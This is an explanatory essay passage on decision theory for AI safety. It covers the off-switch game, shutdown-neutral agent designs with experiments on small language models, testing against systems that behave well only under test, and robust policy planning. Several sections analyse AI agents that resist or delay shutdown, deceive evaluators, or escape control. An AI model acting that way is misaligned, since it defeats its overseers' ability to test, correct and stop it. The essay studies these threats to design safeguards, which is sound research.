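A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, but allows one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is best when

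σ² × (average slope of the person's response) > |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more often the person allows an action as its value rises. It is zero for someone who decides by tossing a coin, so waiting can't be better than both alternatives in that case. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any belief about u and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

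Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive to the robot, so designers could encourage waiting by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The dominance argument also requires that asking the person not lower the payoff. If interrupting them lowers it by 1, waiting yields 9 when the action is harmless and −1 when it is harmful, so waiting no longer dominates, even if the person never errs. Waiting is then best only if the probability of harm is between 2.5% and 90%.

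### When the AI sees something the person can't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation. The assistant can act, switch itself off or wait.

In one of their examples, the assistant has some code that would delete unwanted files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

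| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing from the request. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person stops it, and 2 on version 2.0, so they allow it. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 7/4, the best the two can achieve.

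Given how the person responds, the new plan weakly dominates always waiting. It does better by 3 when legacy code meets version 1.0 and equally well in the other three cases. Dominance therefore now counts against always waiting, even though the person is fully rational and the two sides have identical aims.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait. A second example shows that an assistant does not always wait more often as the person learns more.

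| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. Their best policy is to stop the code on either form of version 1 and allow it on version 2.0. The assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the full number, they should stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. If the assistant waited with code A, it would give up the gain of 1 on version 1.0 without preventing the loss of 2 on version 1.1, so it runs code A immediately and waits only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the person has less control.

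More information can also lower the payoff itself if the person doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. Garber and colleagues show this in an example with three equally likely situations and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

A person who can recognise only situation 3 stops the code in that situation and allows it otherwise, because its average value in the other two situations is positive. The assistant therefore asks about code A and switches itself off when it has code B, for an average payoff of 1/2. A person who can recognise all three situations also stops the code in situation 2, where its average value is −1/2, and the payoff falls to 1/3. The extra knowledge would not lower the payoff if the person realised that the assistant asks only about code A, which is worth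 2 in situation 2.

Letting the assistant and the person communicate doesn't always make the assistant wait more either. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the person. But if it can send only a few different messages, adding one more can take it from always waiting to almost never waiting, because the extra message allows a better division of labour.

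These are constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They see reason for concern even though the assistant waits less only when that raises the payoff for both sides. They argue that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about, possibly including control itself, so the plan with the highest payoff isn't necessarily the one people would want.

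### When the person can't rank the options

So far, the person has assigned a single value to each outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who judges options on several measures and has no fixed way of trading them off, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their robot learns what the person values from past choices, then proposes an alternative to the current arrangement. It can implement the alternative, do nothing, or let the person decide.

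With a single measure, their results agree with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When the robot used only a best estimate of the person's values, without accounting for uncertainty, it never left the decision to the person.

The difficulty is that people choose inconsistently when they have to pick between options they can't compare. Suppose the proposal scores 4 on convenience and 0 on privacy, while the current arrangement scores 0 and 3. The person weighs convenience against privacy, using weights that sum to 1 but vary from one occasion to the next. If the weight on convenience is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the person prefers the proposal whenever that weight is above 3/7, which happens about 76% of the time.

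A robot that assumes a single fixed set of values would treat the other 24% of choices as mistakes. At the average weights, the proposal is worth 2 and the current arrangement 1.5. If the robot is certain of these figures, it expects 2 from implementing the proposal and about 1.88 from asking, so it doesn't ask. The forced choices make the person look unreliable, even though they have done nothing irrational.

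Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. The robot keeps a separate score for each measure, and one option dominates another only if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. In the example, the person declines to rank the options, so the current arrangement stays in place, with scores of 0 and 3. Implementing the proposal would give 4 and 0, so neither option dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, no alternative dominates leaving the decision to that person, whether or not the robot is uncertain about the person's values.

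This restores less than it might seem to. In the original game waiting dominated the alternatives, whereas here it only escapes being dominated. Implementing the proposal escapes too, so the robot needs a further rule before it will reliably ask. (A similar gap appears when someone holds several probability assignments instead of several measures of value, as in the later case of an AI pause.)

Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually without allowing "I can't compare these" as a response. Benavoli and colleagues conclude from their result that this procedure is inherently flawed. Their proof assumes a rational person, but real annotators also make mistakes. If the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of their values, leaving the decision to them is always dominated, even when they can report incomparability.

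### When the AI has the wrong goal

All these models assume that the robot is trying to benefit the person. If faulty training has instead given it a goal that values the action at 10 in both states of the original example, acting yields 10 in both states. Waiting yields 10 in one state and 0 in the other, where the action is harmful and the person stops it. The person's good judgement therefore makes waiting worse for the robot, and acting weakly dominates waiting.

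Adding a bonus for obedience to a robot's goal doesn't guarantee that it will shut down when told to. If the bonus is 100, a robot with 34 tasks left, each worth 3, would gain 102 by carrying on. Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options first by whether they follow the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. They acknowledge that absolute priorities are awkward under uncertainty, since a robot that gave absolute priority to never killing anyone might refuse to drive a car. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty.

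In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) doubts that developers can rely on instilling an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it manipulates a user into not pressing the shutdown button, but not if the user chooses not to press it because the agent has satisfied them. Thornley therefore looks for a simpler property that would make an agent safe to switch off even if its goals were wrong.

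Ordinary indifference about when shutdown happens is fragile, though it is the obvious candidate. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short history and a long one, slightly improving the long one makes the agent prefer it and gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, while slightly improving the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

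Thornley proposes training agents whose lack of preference remains after such changes. These agents have preferences between many pairs of histories in which shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps, but none between any two histories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

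People also have gaps of this kind in their preferences. In Thornley's example, someone might choose either option when offered pistachio or mint ice cream, and either when offered pistachio or mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. The agent's gaps are much larger, because no improvement to a long history would make the agent prefer it to a short one.

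In practice, an agent is uncertain about when shutdown will come, so each of its options could lead to histories of several lengths. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, adds a rule for these cases called *timestep dominance*. Option X timestep-dominates option Y if both of these conditions hold:

- For every timestep at which shutdown might occur, X has at least as high an expected utility as Y, conditional on shutdown at that timestep.
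- For at least one such timestep, X has a higher expected utility than Y.

The agent never chooses an option that another available option timestep-dominates. The expectations use the agent's own beliefs.

Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips, and shutdown can come early or late.

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Probability that shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
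| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 3 | 9 | 0.9 |

Giving up one paperclip to delay shutdown raises the expected number of paperclips from 7 to 8.4, so an ordinary maximiser would do it. But leaving the button alone yields one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, so it timestep-dominates the delay. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, even though nobody would want it to have the goal of making paperclips.

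Like the argument for disarmament, the agent's reasoning ignores its influence on which column it ends up in. That is a mistake for an agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible, but its designers want an agent that gives no weight to its influence over its own shutdown.

Slight changes to the dominated option in the table can stop timestep dominance from ruling it out. If the delay didn't reduce the number of paperclips, the two options would tie in both columns and the rule would allow the delay. The rule would also allow an action that delayed shutdown and produced 11 paperclips if shutdown came late, because neither option would then be better in both columns. Thornley (2025) derives a stronger rule from the same-length condition and some further assumptions. Under this rule, the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the probability of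 shutdown at any moment. It can therefore make trade-offs, such as accepting fewer paperclips if shutdown is early in return for many more if it is late, but it still won't give up paperclips merely to change the probability of shutdown.

Economists and philosophers commonly object that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent holds a good short history, swaps it for a long one because it has no preference between them, and then swaps the long one for a worse short history. Each swap was permissible, but the agent ends up with something worse than it started with. An agent might fill the gaps in its preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing the last swap. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but an engineer only needs agents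 to be able to do it.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues first tried to train this property in simple agents that collect coins on a grid (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen and colleagues extended the method to more complex agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

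During training, an agent goes through 32 rounds that look identical to it, and the reward for a history length shrinks each time the agent chooses that length again. The agent can't tell which lengths it chose earlier, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and collect as much as possible within that length.

Cullen and colleagues measure *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and *usefulness* by the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. Both scores run from 0 to 1 in their tests. On tasks they hadn't trained on, the two language models scored about 1 on both measures. The grid agents scored about 0.75, and scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents with conventional training.

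A separate test measured whether the language models would choose to influence when shutdown happened. In each of 500 written problems, doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score conditional on every history length, as in the paperclip table. Training roughly halved the average probability of this choice, which had been 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama and fell to 0.30 and 0.23. For each model, the share of problems in which it was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

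The change is large for models that had been trained only on problems without uncertainty. But a neutral agent should never pay, and these models still gave paying a substantial probability. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every history length, which suggests that it learned to avoid such options in general rather than to be neutral. Choosing between labelled answers to a written problem is also a much easier test than a long task in which an agent has to notice, unprompted, that its actions affect its shutdown.

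Another gap is that an agent might create other agents. Someone replying to comments on the forum version of Cullen and colleagues' paper accepts that the same-length condition alone doesn't prevent this if creating them looks worthwhile at every possible history length. They add that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions from its overseers.

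### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents perform badly whenever running for longer would be valuable. He compares them to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because not paying would leave them richer whether or not they went to jail.

Suppose an agent can choose between a short run, where it can collect 2 coins, and a long run, where it can collect 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 51 on average, while an ordinary agent always collects 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it collects everything available in whichever run it chooses. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, since the long run could be worth any amount. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They don't use it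 because an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they are trying to remove.

How much this matters depends partly on what counts as shutdown. If running out of power counts, a neutral robot wouldn't give up anything to recharge its battery just to keep working. Designers could avoid that by counting only a button press as shutdown, but they would then have to make the agent draw the same distinction. A commenter on the forum version of *The Shutdown Problem* guesses, without much confidence, that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple an agent.

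Thorstad also questions whether the problem is hard enough to justify the solution's drawbacks. An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcomes it expects without shutdown will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of a person asking the agent to shut down. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to comply simply because it was asked. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

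This weakens the case for expecting every capable agent to resist shutdown, but it relies on the agent having some concern for what people want. Thornley's proposal is meant as a further safeguard in case developers fail to instil that concern. The paperclip agent in the table would learn from a request only that shutdown had become more likely, and without neutrality it would have a stronger reason to accept a loss to delay it.

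## Comparing AI policies across scenarios: how a longer threat list weakens the test

Developers who train an AI system to accept shutdown still have to test whether the training worked. A system with the wrong goals might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. The original release decision left out this possibility. Once we add it as a third state, we can no longer use dominance to discard any of the five rules.

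### A dangerous system that passes the test

Suppose a dangerous system of this new kind sets off the alarm with probability 0.02, compared with 0.1 for a safe system and 0.8 for an ordinary dangerous one. The losses stay the same, and a limited release still has a risk of 15 whenever the system is dangerous.

| Rule | Safe | Dangerous, usually caught | Dangerous, behaves well under test |
|---|---|---|---|
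| Always release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold on alarm | 1 | 20 | 98 |
| Limited release | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Hold on no alarm | 9 | 80 | 2 |
| Always hold | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The absurd rule "hold on no alarm" releases the system only when the alarm sounds. In the new state it holds the system back 98% of the time, so its risk there is only 2, and "hold on alarm" no longer dominates it.

No mixture of the other rules dominates "hold on no alarm" either. Suppose the prior probability is 0.8 that the system is safe and 0.2 that it is dangerous in the new way. "Hold on no alarm" then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. The next best rule, "always hold", has an expected loss of 8. Mixing the other rules averages their expected losses, so every such mixture has an expected loss of at least 8. To dominate "hold on no alarm", a mixture would need 7.6 or less.

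The rule is even sensible under this prior. A safe system is five times as likely to set off the alarm as a dangerous one that behaves well under test, so an alarm lowers the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:20. Releasing the system is worthwhile when those odds are below 1:10.

Hardly anyone would hold such a prior, because it assigns zero probability to ordinary danger. If the new threat has a probability of 20%, "always hold" does better than the absurd rule once the probability of ordinary danger exceeds about 0.5%. But dominance can discard only rules that are bad under every prior, including implausible ones like this.

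The limited release also becomes admissible again. If the probabilities of the three states are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, its expected loss is 8.7, compared with 9 for "always hold" and more for the others. The remaining three rules are still admissible.

Better evidence about the test could make the absurd rule, "hold on no alarm", inadmissible again. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the limited release and "always hold" gives risks of 9, 7.5 and 7.5. This mixture dominates "hold on no alarm" if the test catches at least 7.5% of the systems that try to pass it. Developers might be able to show that it does by testing systems they have trained to hide their faults.

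### How many policies survive

A simple model shows how quickly dominance weakens as the list of scenarios grows. Suppose 100 policies have a random ranking in each scenario, with no ties, and the rankings are independent of each other. The table gives the expected number of policies that no other single policy dominates.

| Scenarios | Expected number of undominated policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
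| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

To derive these figures, let M(n, k) be the expected number of undominated policies among n policies in k scenarios. With one scenario, only the best policy is undominated, so M(n, 1) = 1. With more scenarios, we can rank the policies from best to worst in the last one. The j-th policy beats every policy ranked below it in that scenario, so only those ranked above it can dominate it. It is therefore undominated overall exactly when it is undominated among the first j policies in the other k − 1 scenarios.

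On average, M(j, k − 1) of those j policies are undominated. Each is equally likely to be among them, because the last scenario's ranking provides no information about the others. The j-th policy therefore survives with probability M(j, k − 1)/j, and adding up these probabilities gives

M(n, k) = M(1, k − 1)/1 + M(2, k − 1)/2 + … + M(n, k − 1)/n.

For two scenarios this is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the later rows. Allowing mixtures would rule out more policies, but calculating how many requires the sizes of the losses as well as the rankings.

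Real scenarios are rarely independent. If the policies rank in nearly the same order under two scenarios, adding the second has little effect on which policies survive, and none if the orders are identical. If the orders are opposite, all 100 policies survive with only two scenarios. Opposite rankings are often a problem for safety policies, because stricter precautions help when a danger is real and have drawbacks when it isn't.

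Suppose the 100 policies combine ten tests of different quality with ten degrees of caution. A better test improves the result whether the system is safe or dangerous, while more caution helps only if it is dangerous. Only the ten policies that use the best test survive the dominance test. Adding another ordinary kind of danger changes nothing, because it favours the same test. But suppose analysts add a system that exploits the tests, so that the better a test usually is, the more it misleads. If the choice of test matters more than the degree of caution, all 100 policies survive. Adding one scenario that reverses the usual ranking of tests can therefore weaken the dominance test more than adding many that keep the ranking the same.

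### Robust decision making

Analysts who work with long lists of scenarios usually give up on dominance and look for policies that do reasonably well across the list. The best-known method is *robust decision making*. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts use a model to calculate how each candidate policy performs in many possible futures. They then identify the conditions in which a promising policy fails, and either revise it or plan to change course if those conditions appear. Lempert's example is a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

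One way to compare the results is to set a limit on regret. In the release table, every regret still equals the corresponding risk. If decision makers accept regret of up to 20, "always hold" and the limited release pass in all three states, "hold on alarm" and "hold on no alarm" pass in two, and "always release" passes in one. Requiring a pass in every state eliminates three rules that dominance would keep, but decision makers must then agree on the sizes of the losses and on the limit.

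Analysts may instead count the scenarios in which each policy passes. This is more forgiving, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities, because counting passes is equivalent to giving every scenario on the list the same probability. "Hold on alarm" and the absurd rule tie here, with two passes each. If the analysts listed three ways a dangerous system might behave well under test as separate scenarios, the absurd rule would pass in four of five scenarios and "hold on alarm" in only two. Duplicate scenarios don't affect dominance or the largest regret.

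The US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from one such list, a set of 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 were about terrorism, which skewed the capabilities towards that threat, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

Minimax regret avoids the counting problem but can give one unlikely scenario a great deal of influence. With the third state added, it selects the limited release with probability 10/17 and "always hold" otherwise, so the decision doesn't depend on the test result. The largest regret is about 8.8. Someone with a prior might still use the test. If the total probability of danger is 10%, "hold on alarm" still has the lowest expected loss as long as the new kind of danger accounts for no more than about 7.4 of those 10 percentage points.

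Climate economists have also used minimax regret in completed studies. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites Iverson (2012), who applied it to DICE-2007, a model that links the economy and the climate. Iverson treated three things as uncertain: how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, and how much weight to give the environment compared with economic growth. The last is a disagreement about values, so comparing regrets across those scenarios requires a common scale for the competing values.

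### Robustness standards for AI developers

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues for using robust decision making to govern the most advanced AI systems. The developers of these systems publish safety policies that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards or block a release. Mengesha thinks these policies focus too much on prevention, since even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure.

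When people plan around a forecast, they may disagree about it and do nothing, or accept it and be unprepared when something else happens. Mengesha and colleagues point to the UK, where an influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19.

Mengesha wants developers to explain both what would trigger a response and how they would respond in a range of scenarios. The triggers should include signs of harm in society as well as technical measurements. One neglected scenario is a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that also compromises safety procedures in biological laboratories.

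Under the proposed *Scenario Response Registry*, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources or government contracts, and they could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised.

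The proposal has an advantage over a forecast because people can say what they would do in a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe. In Mengesha's explanation, players who are unsure how others will respond expect less cooperation and so contribute less themselves. Publishing plans could reduce that uncertainty.

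But companies can also learn from each other's plans that others won't cooperate. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower some safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If several companies filed conditional plans like this, one company's decision to relax its safeguards could lead the others to relax theirs. As with nuclear disarmament, the states of the world would have to include how each competitor responds to the plans it sees.

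Mengesha writes that arrangements for coordination "can still dominate uncoordinated responses". This cannot mean dominance in the technical sense, because Mengesha also lists drawbacks. Companies have to map scenarios in advance and keep monitoring for warning signs, and false alarms can damage confidence in the standards. If no crisis occurs, companies might have been better off without the arrangements. The case for them depends on crises being likely or serious enough to justify these drawbacks.

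### A pilot with 28 scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues applied a related method to government preparations for AI crises. They drew up 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios, they chose pairs of opposite features, such as intended and unintended harm, and looked for scenarios that combined them differently. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to contain a deployed AI system, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

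The team first judged whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. They calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability met the conditions of five decision rules, rather than combining the ratings into a total score.

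Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation passed in 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing deployed systems had the highest share, at 32% (about nine).

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings remain this stable in a full study, a government could start preparing before settling its attitude to risk. That is promising, but some of the agreement comes from the design. Four of the five rules use the same minimum for effectiveness, and the fifth, which sets a higher minimum, produces a different order. Each capability also had at most two ratings, and the researchers say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

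The pilot ranks capabilities without discarding any. Dominance would probably help little with this many scenarios. If 100 policies were ranked independently in each of 28 scenarios, the expected number discarded would be less than 0.0001. Dominance is more likely in the pilot than in that model because the three-point scales produce ties and some capabilities do well in many scenarios. But the researchers wanted priorities, not just a list of undominated capabilities.

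No completed study appears to have run competing AI policies through a quantitative model of many futures and reported which ones failed. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that testing capabilities across many possible futures had yet to be "applied seriously to AI". Their pilot is the closest example, but the researchers filled it in using their own judgement rather than a model. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) compared legal and policy measures by surveying 24 US-based experts, so it also relied on judgement rather than simulated scenarios.

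### Are "no-regret" steps free of regret?

Some policy researchers claim that certain steps are worth taking whatever happens with AI. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, sets out six broad strategies and identifies several "no-regret steps" as a foundation for a national strategy. Taken literally, "no-regret" is a dominance claim, meaning that in every future the country does at least as well with the step as without it.

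If a step costs c and its benefit in state s is b(s), the claim holds only if c ≤ b(s) for every s, which means the cost can't exceed the step's smallest benefit across the futures on the list. Preparations for a particular threat usually have no benefit if that threat never appears, so they fail this test if they cost anything.

In another RAND publication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly argues that measures to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI failures, can pay off in any AI future. Jackson considers four scenarios, from one where the benefits of AI greatly exceed the costs of accidents and misuse to one where the reverse is true. In an illustration of the two middle scenarios, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents eventually does better than the country that adopted it first.

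The size of that advantage depends on what the measures cost. Suppose AI produces benefits worth 100 in each scenario, resilience reduces the cost of incidents by 5%, and the measures cost 2.

| Scenario | Cost of incidents | Saving from resilience | Net gain after paying 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 10 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Small net benefit | 95 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Small net cost | 103 | 5.15 | 3.15 |
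| Large net cost | 200 | 10 | 8 |

In the third scenario, the measures turn a net loss of 3 into a gain of 0.15. But in the first they cost more than they save, so they would dominate doing nothing only if they cost 0.5 or less. Jackson acknowledges that some measures are expensive. For example, an electricity company that can operate its network manually is better protected against an AI failure, but it must pay to maintain the manual system alongside the automated one.

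A better defence of the claim is that some measures have benefits unrelated to AI. Jackson gives the example of biosecurity, which helps against natural diseases even if nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon. If those benefits exceed the cost in every future, the measure dominates doing nothing, and people can support it without agreeing about AI.

Even then, it may not dominate other ways of spending the money. Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. One saves 3 in every future, and the other saves 12 in one future and nothing in the rest. Neither dominates the other, although the first might dominate doing nothing. Calling a step "no-regret" can hide this choice by leaving the alternatives off the list.

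The benefits may also depend on taking several steps together. In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary and impossible to replace. Mengesha and colleagues therefore warn that a government with only some of them may in effect have none. A step that looks harmless could then waste money unless the government also takes the others.

The paper's definition of "no-regret" is less strict than dominance. It counts the scenarios in which a capability is relevant, has more than a negligible effect and has at most moderate side effects. A capability can therefore rank highly even if it is useless in some scenarios or does moderate harm to other people. All 28 scenarios are crises, so the comparison leaves out the future in which no crisis happens and the government has paid for preparations it didn't need.

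The pilot does suggest one step that comes close to dominance: deciding in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis. Mengesha and colleagues consider this relatively budget-neutral. It could still backfire if a crisis fell into more than one category and the wrong institution took charge. Because of that possibility, the step fails the dominance test, however small the loss, but it could fairly be called "low-regret" if the damage was easy to correct.

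Another RAND strategy aims to reduce the danger of an international race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and protect technological progress. This is a hedge against several possible futures and doesn't have to be the best policy in every one. Its value also depends on how rivals respond, since resilience deters an attack only if potential attackers recognise it.

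For steps that fail the dominance test, governments can calculate how likely a threat has to be for the benefits to justify the cost. A RAND report published in October 2025 applies this kind of reasoning to preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks. Jackson reports that the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 cost US firms more than $5 billion. A programme that cost $100 million a year and halved the damage from a $5 billion incident like this one would save $2.5 billion per incident, so it would be worthwhile if the annual probability of an incident was at least 4%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both support the programme, even though it would waste $100 million in any year without an incident.

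## An AI pause: choosing when some threats have not been thought of

Governments can work out how likely a known threat has to be before a precaution against it is worth taking, but they can't do this for a threat nobody has thought of. An AI pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, could prevent some such threats and create others. Philosophers call a failure to conceive of relevant possibilities *unawareness*. Under unawareness, dominance rules out very few policies, and comparing policies by expected value also becomes harder.

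### A state for everything else

Dominance reasoning requires a complete list of states. We can complete any list by adding a *catch-all* state that covers everything left out, but we then have to specify how well each policy would do in that state.

Suppose a government has decided on a pause and must choose between inspecting data centres and trusting developers to comply. Inspections have a lower loss in both of the states it has thought of. (They help even if developers comply, because they reassure rival countries.)

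| | Developers cheat | Developers comply | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 30 | 4 | x |
| Trust | 80 | 5 | y |

Inspecting dominates trusting only if x can't be greater than y, and the description of the catch-all doesn't guarantee that. Perhaps x is 10 and y is 1,000, or the other way round. Inspecting could be worse if, for example, a saboteur used the inspectors' records to find the data centres. Once someone has thought of that threat, though, it belongs on the list, and the catch-all covers only what is still missing.

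In the earlier framework, each way of filling in the last column counts as a separate state. If the column can contain any pair of losses, neither policy dominates the other. The same holds for any number of policies, because each has a lower loss than all the others in some state. No mixture of the others can match it in that state, so every policy is admissible, including those that do badly against every listed threat. Adding listed scenarios weakened the dominance test gradually, but a single unconstrained catch-all is enough to stop it from ruling out any policy.

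A prior helps only if we can also set some limit on the unlisted losses. Suppose inspecting saves 20 on average across the listed states, and the catch-all has a probability of 1%. Trusting is still better overall if it saves more than 0.99 × 20/0.01 = 1,980 in the catch-all. A factory owner may be able to show that no accident on the site could do that much damage. Such a limit is much harder to set when the stakes include human survival.

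Dominance still works when two policies differ only in a known respect. Suppose two contractors offer identical inspection equipment and one charges 2 less. The same things will happen in the catch-all under either contract, so if the cheaper contract's loss there is x, the more expensive one's is x + 2. The cheaper contract therefore dominates even though nobody knows x. The argument depends on a limit on the *difference* between the losses. It also requires the government to be right that the contracts are otherwise identical. They never quite are for someone who counts every consequence of a choice, however remote, because the government will spend the money it saves on something else, which will have unforeseen effects.

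### Several priors at once

One policy strictly dominates another only if it has the higher expected value under every possible prior. Few people take every prior seriously, but many doubt that the evidence about an AI pause singles out just one. They can instead hold a *set of priors*, which some philosophers call a representor, and include only the priors that the evidence leaves open. Two rules for choosing with such a set are common:

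- *Maximality* permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every prior in the set.
- *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one prior in the set.

If the set contains a single prior, both rules amount to maximising expected value. If it contains every prior, maximality discards only strictly dominated options.

An essay in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a collection on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, applies maximality to an AI pause. Suppose the probability that a pause lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) could be anything from 0.45 to 0.65. To make the example concrete, let supporting a pause be worth 1 if the pause lowers the risk and −1 if it raises the risk, and opposing a pause be worth the reverse.

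| | Expected value at 0.45 | Expected value at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Oppose a pause | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

No option is better than another in both columns, so maximality permits all three. E-admissibility also permits all three, although doing nothing ties for best only when the probability is exactly 0.5 and is never the sole best option.

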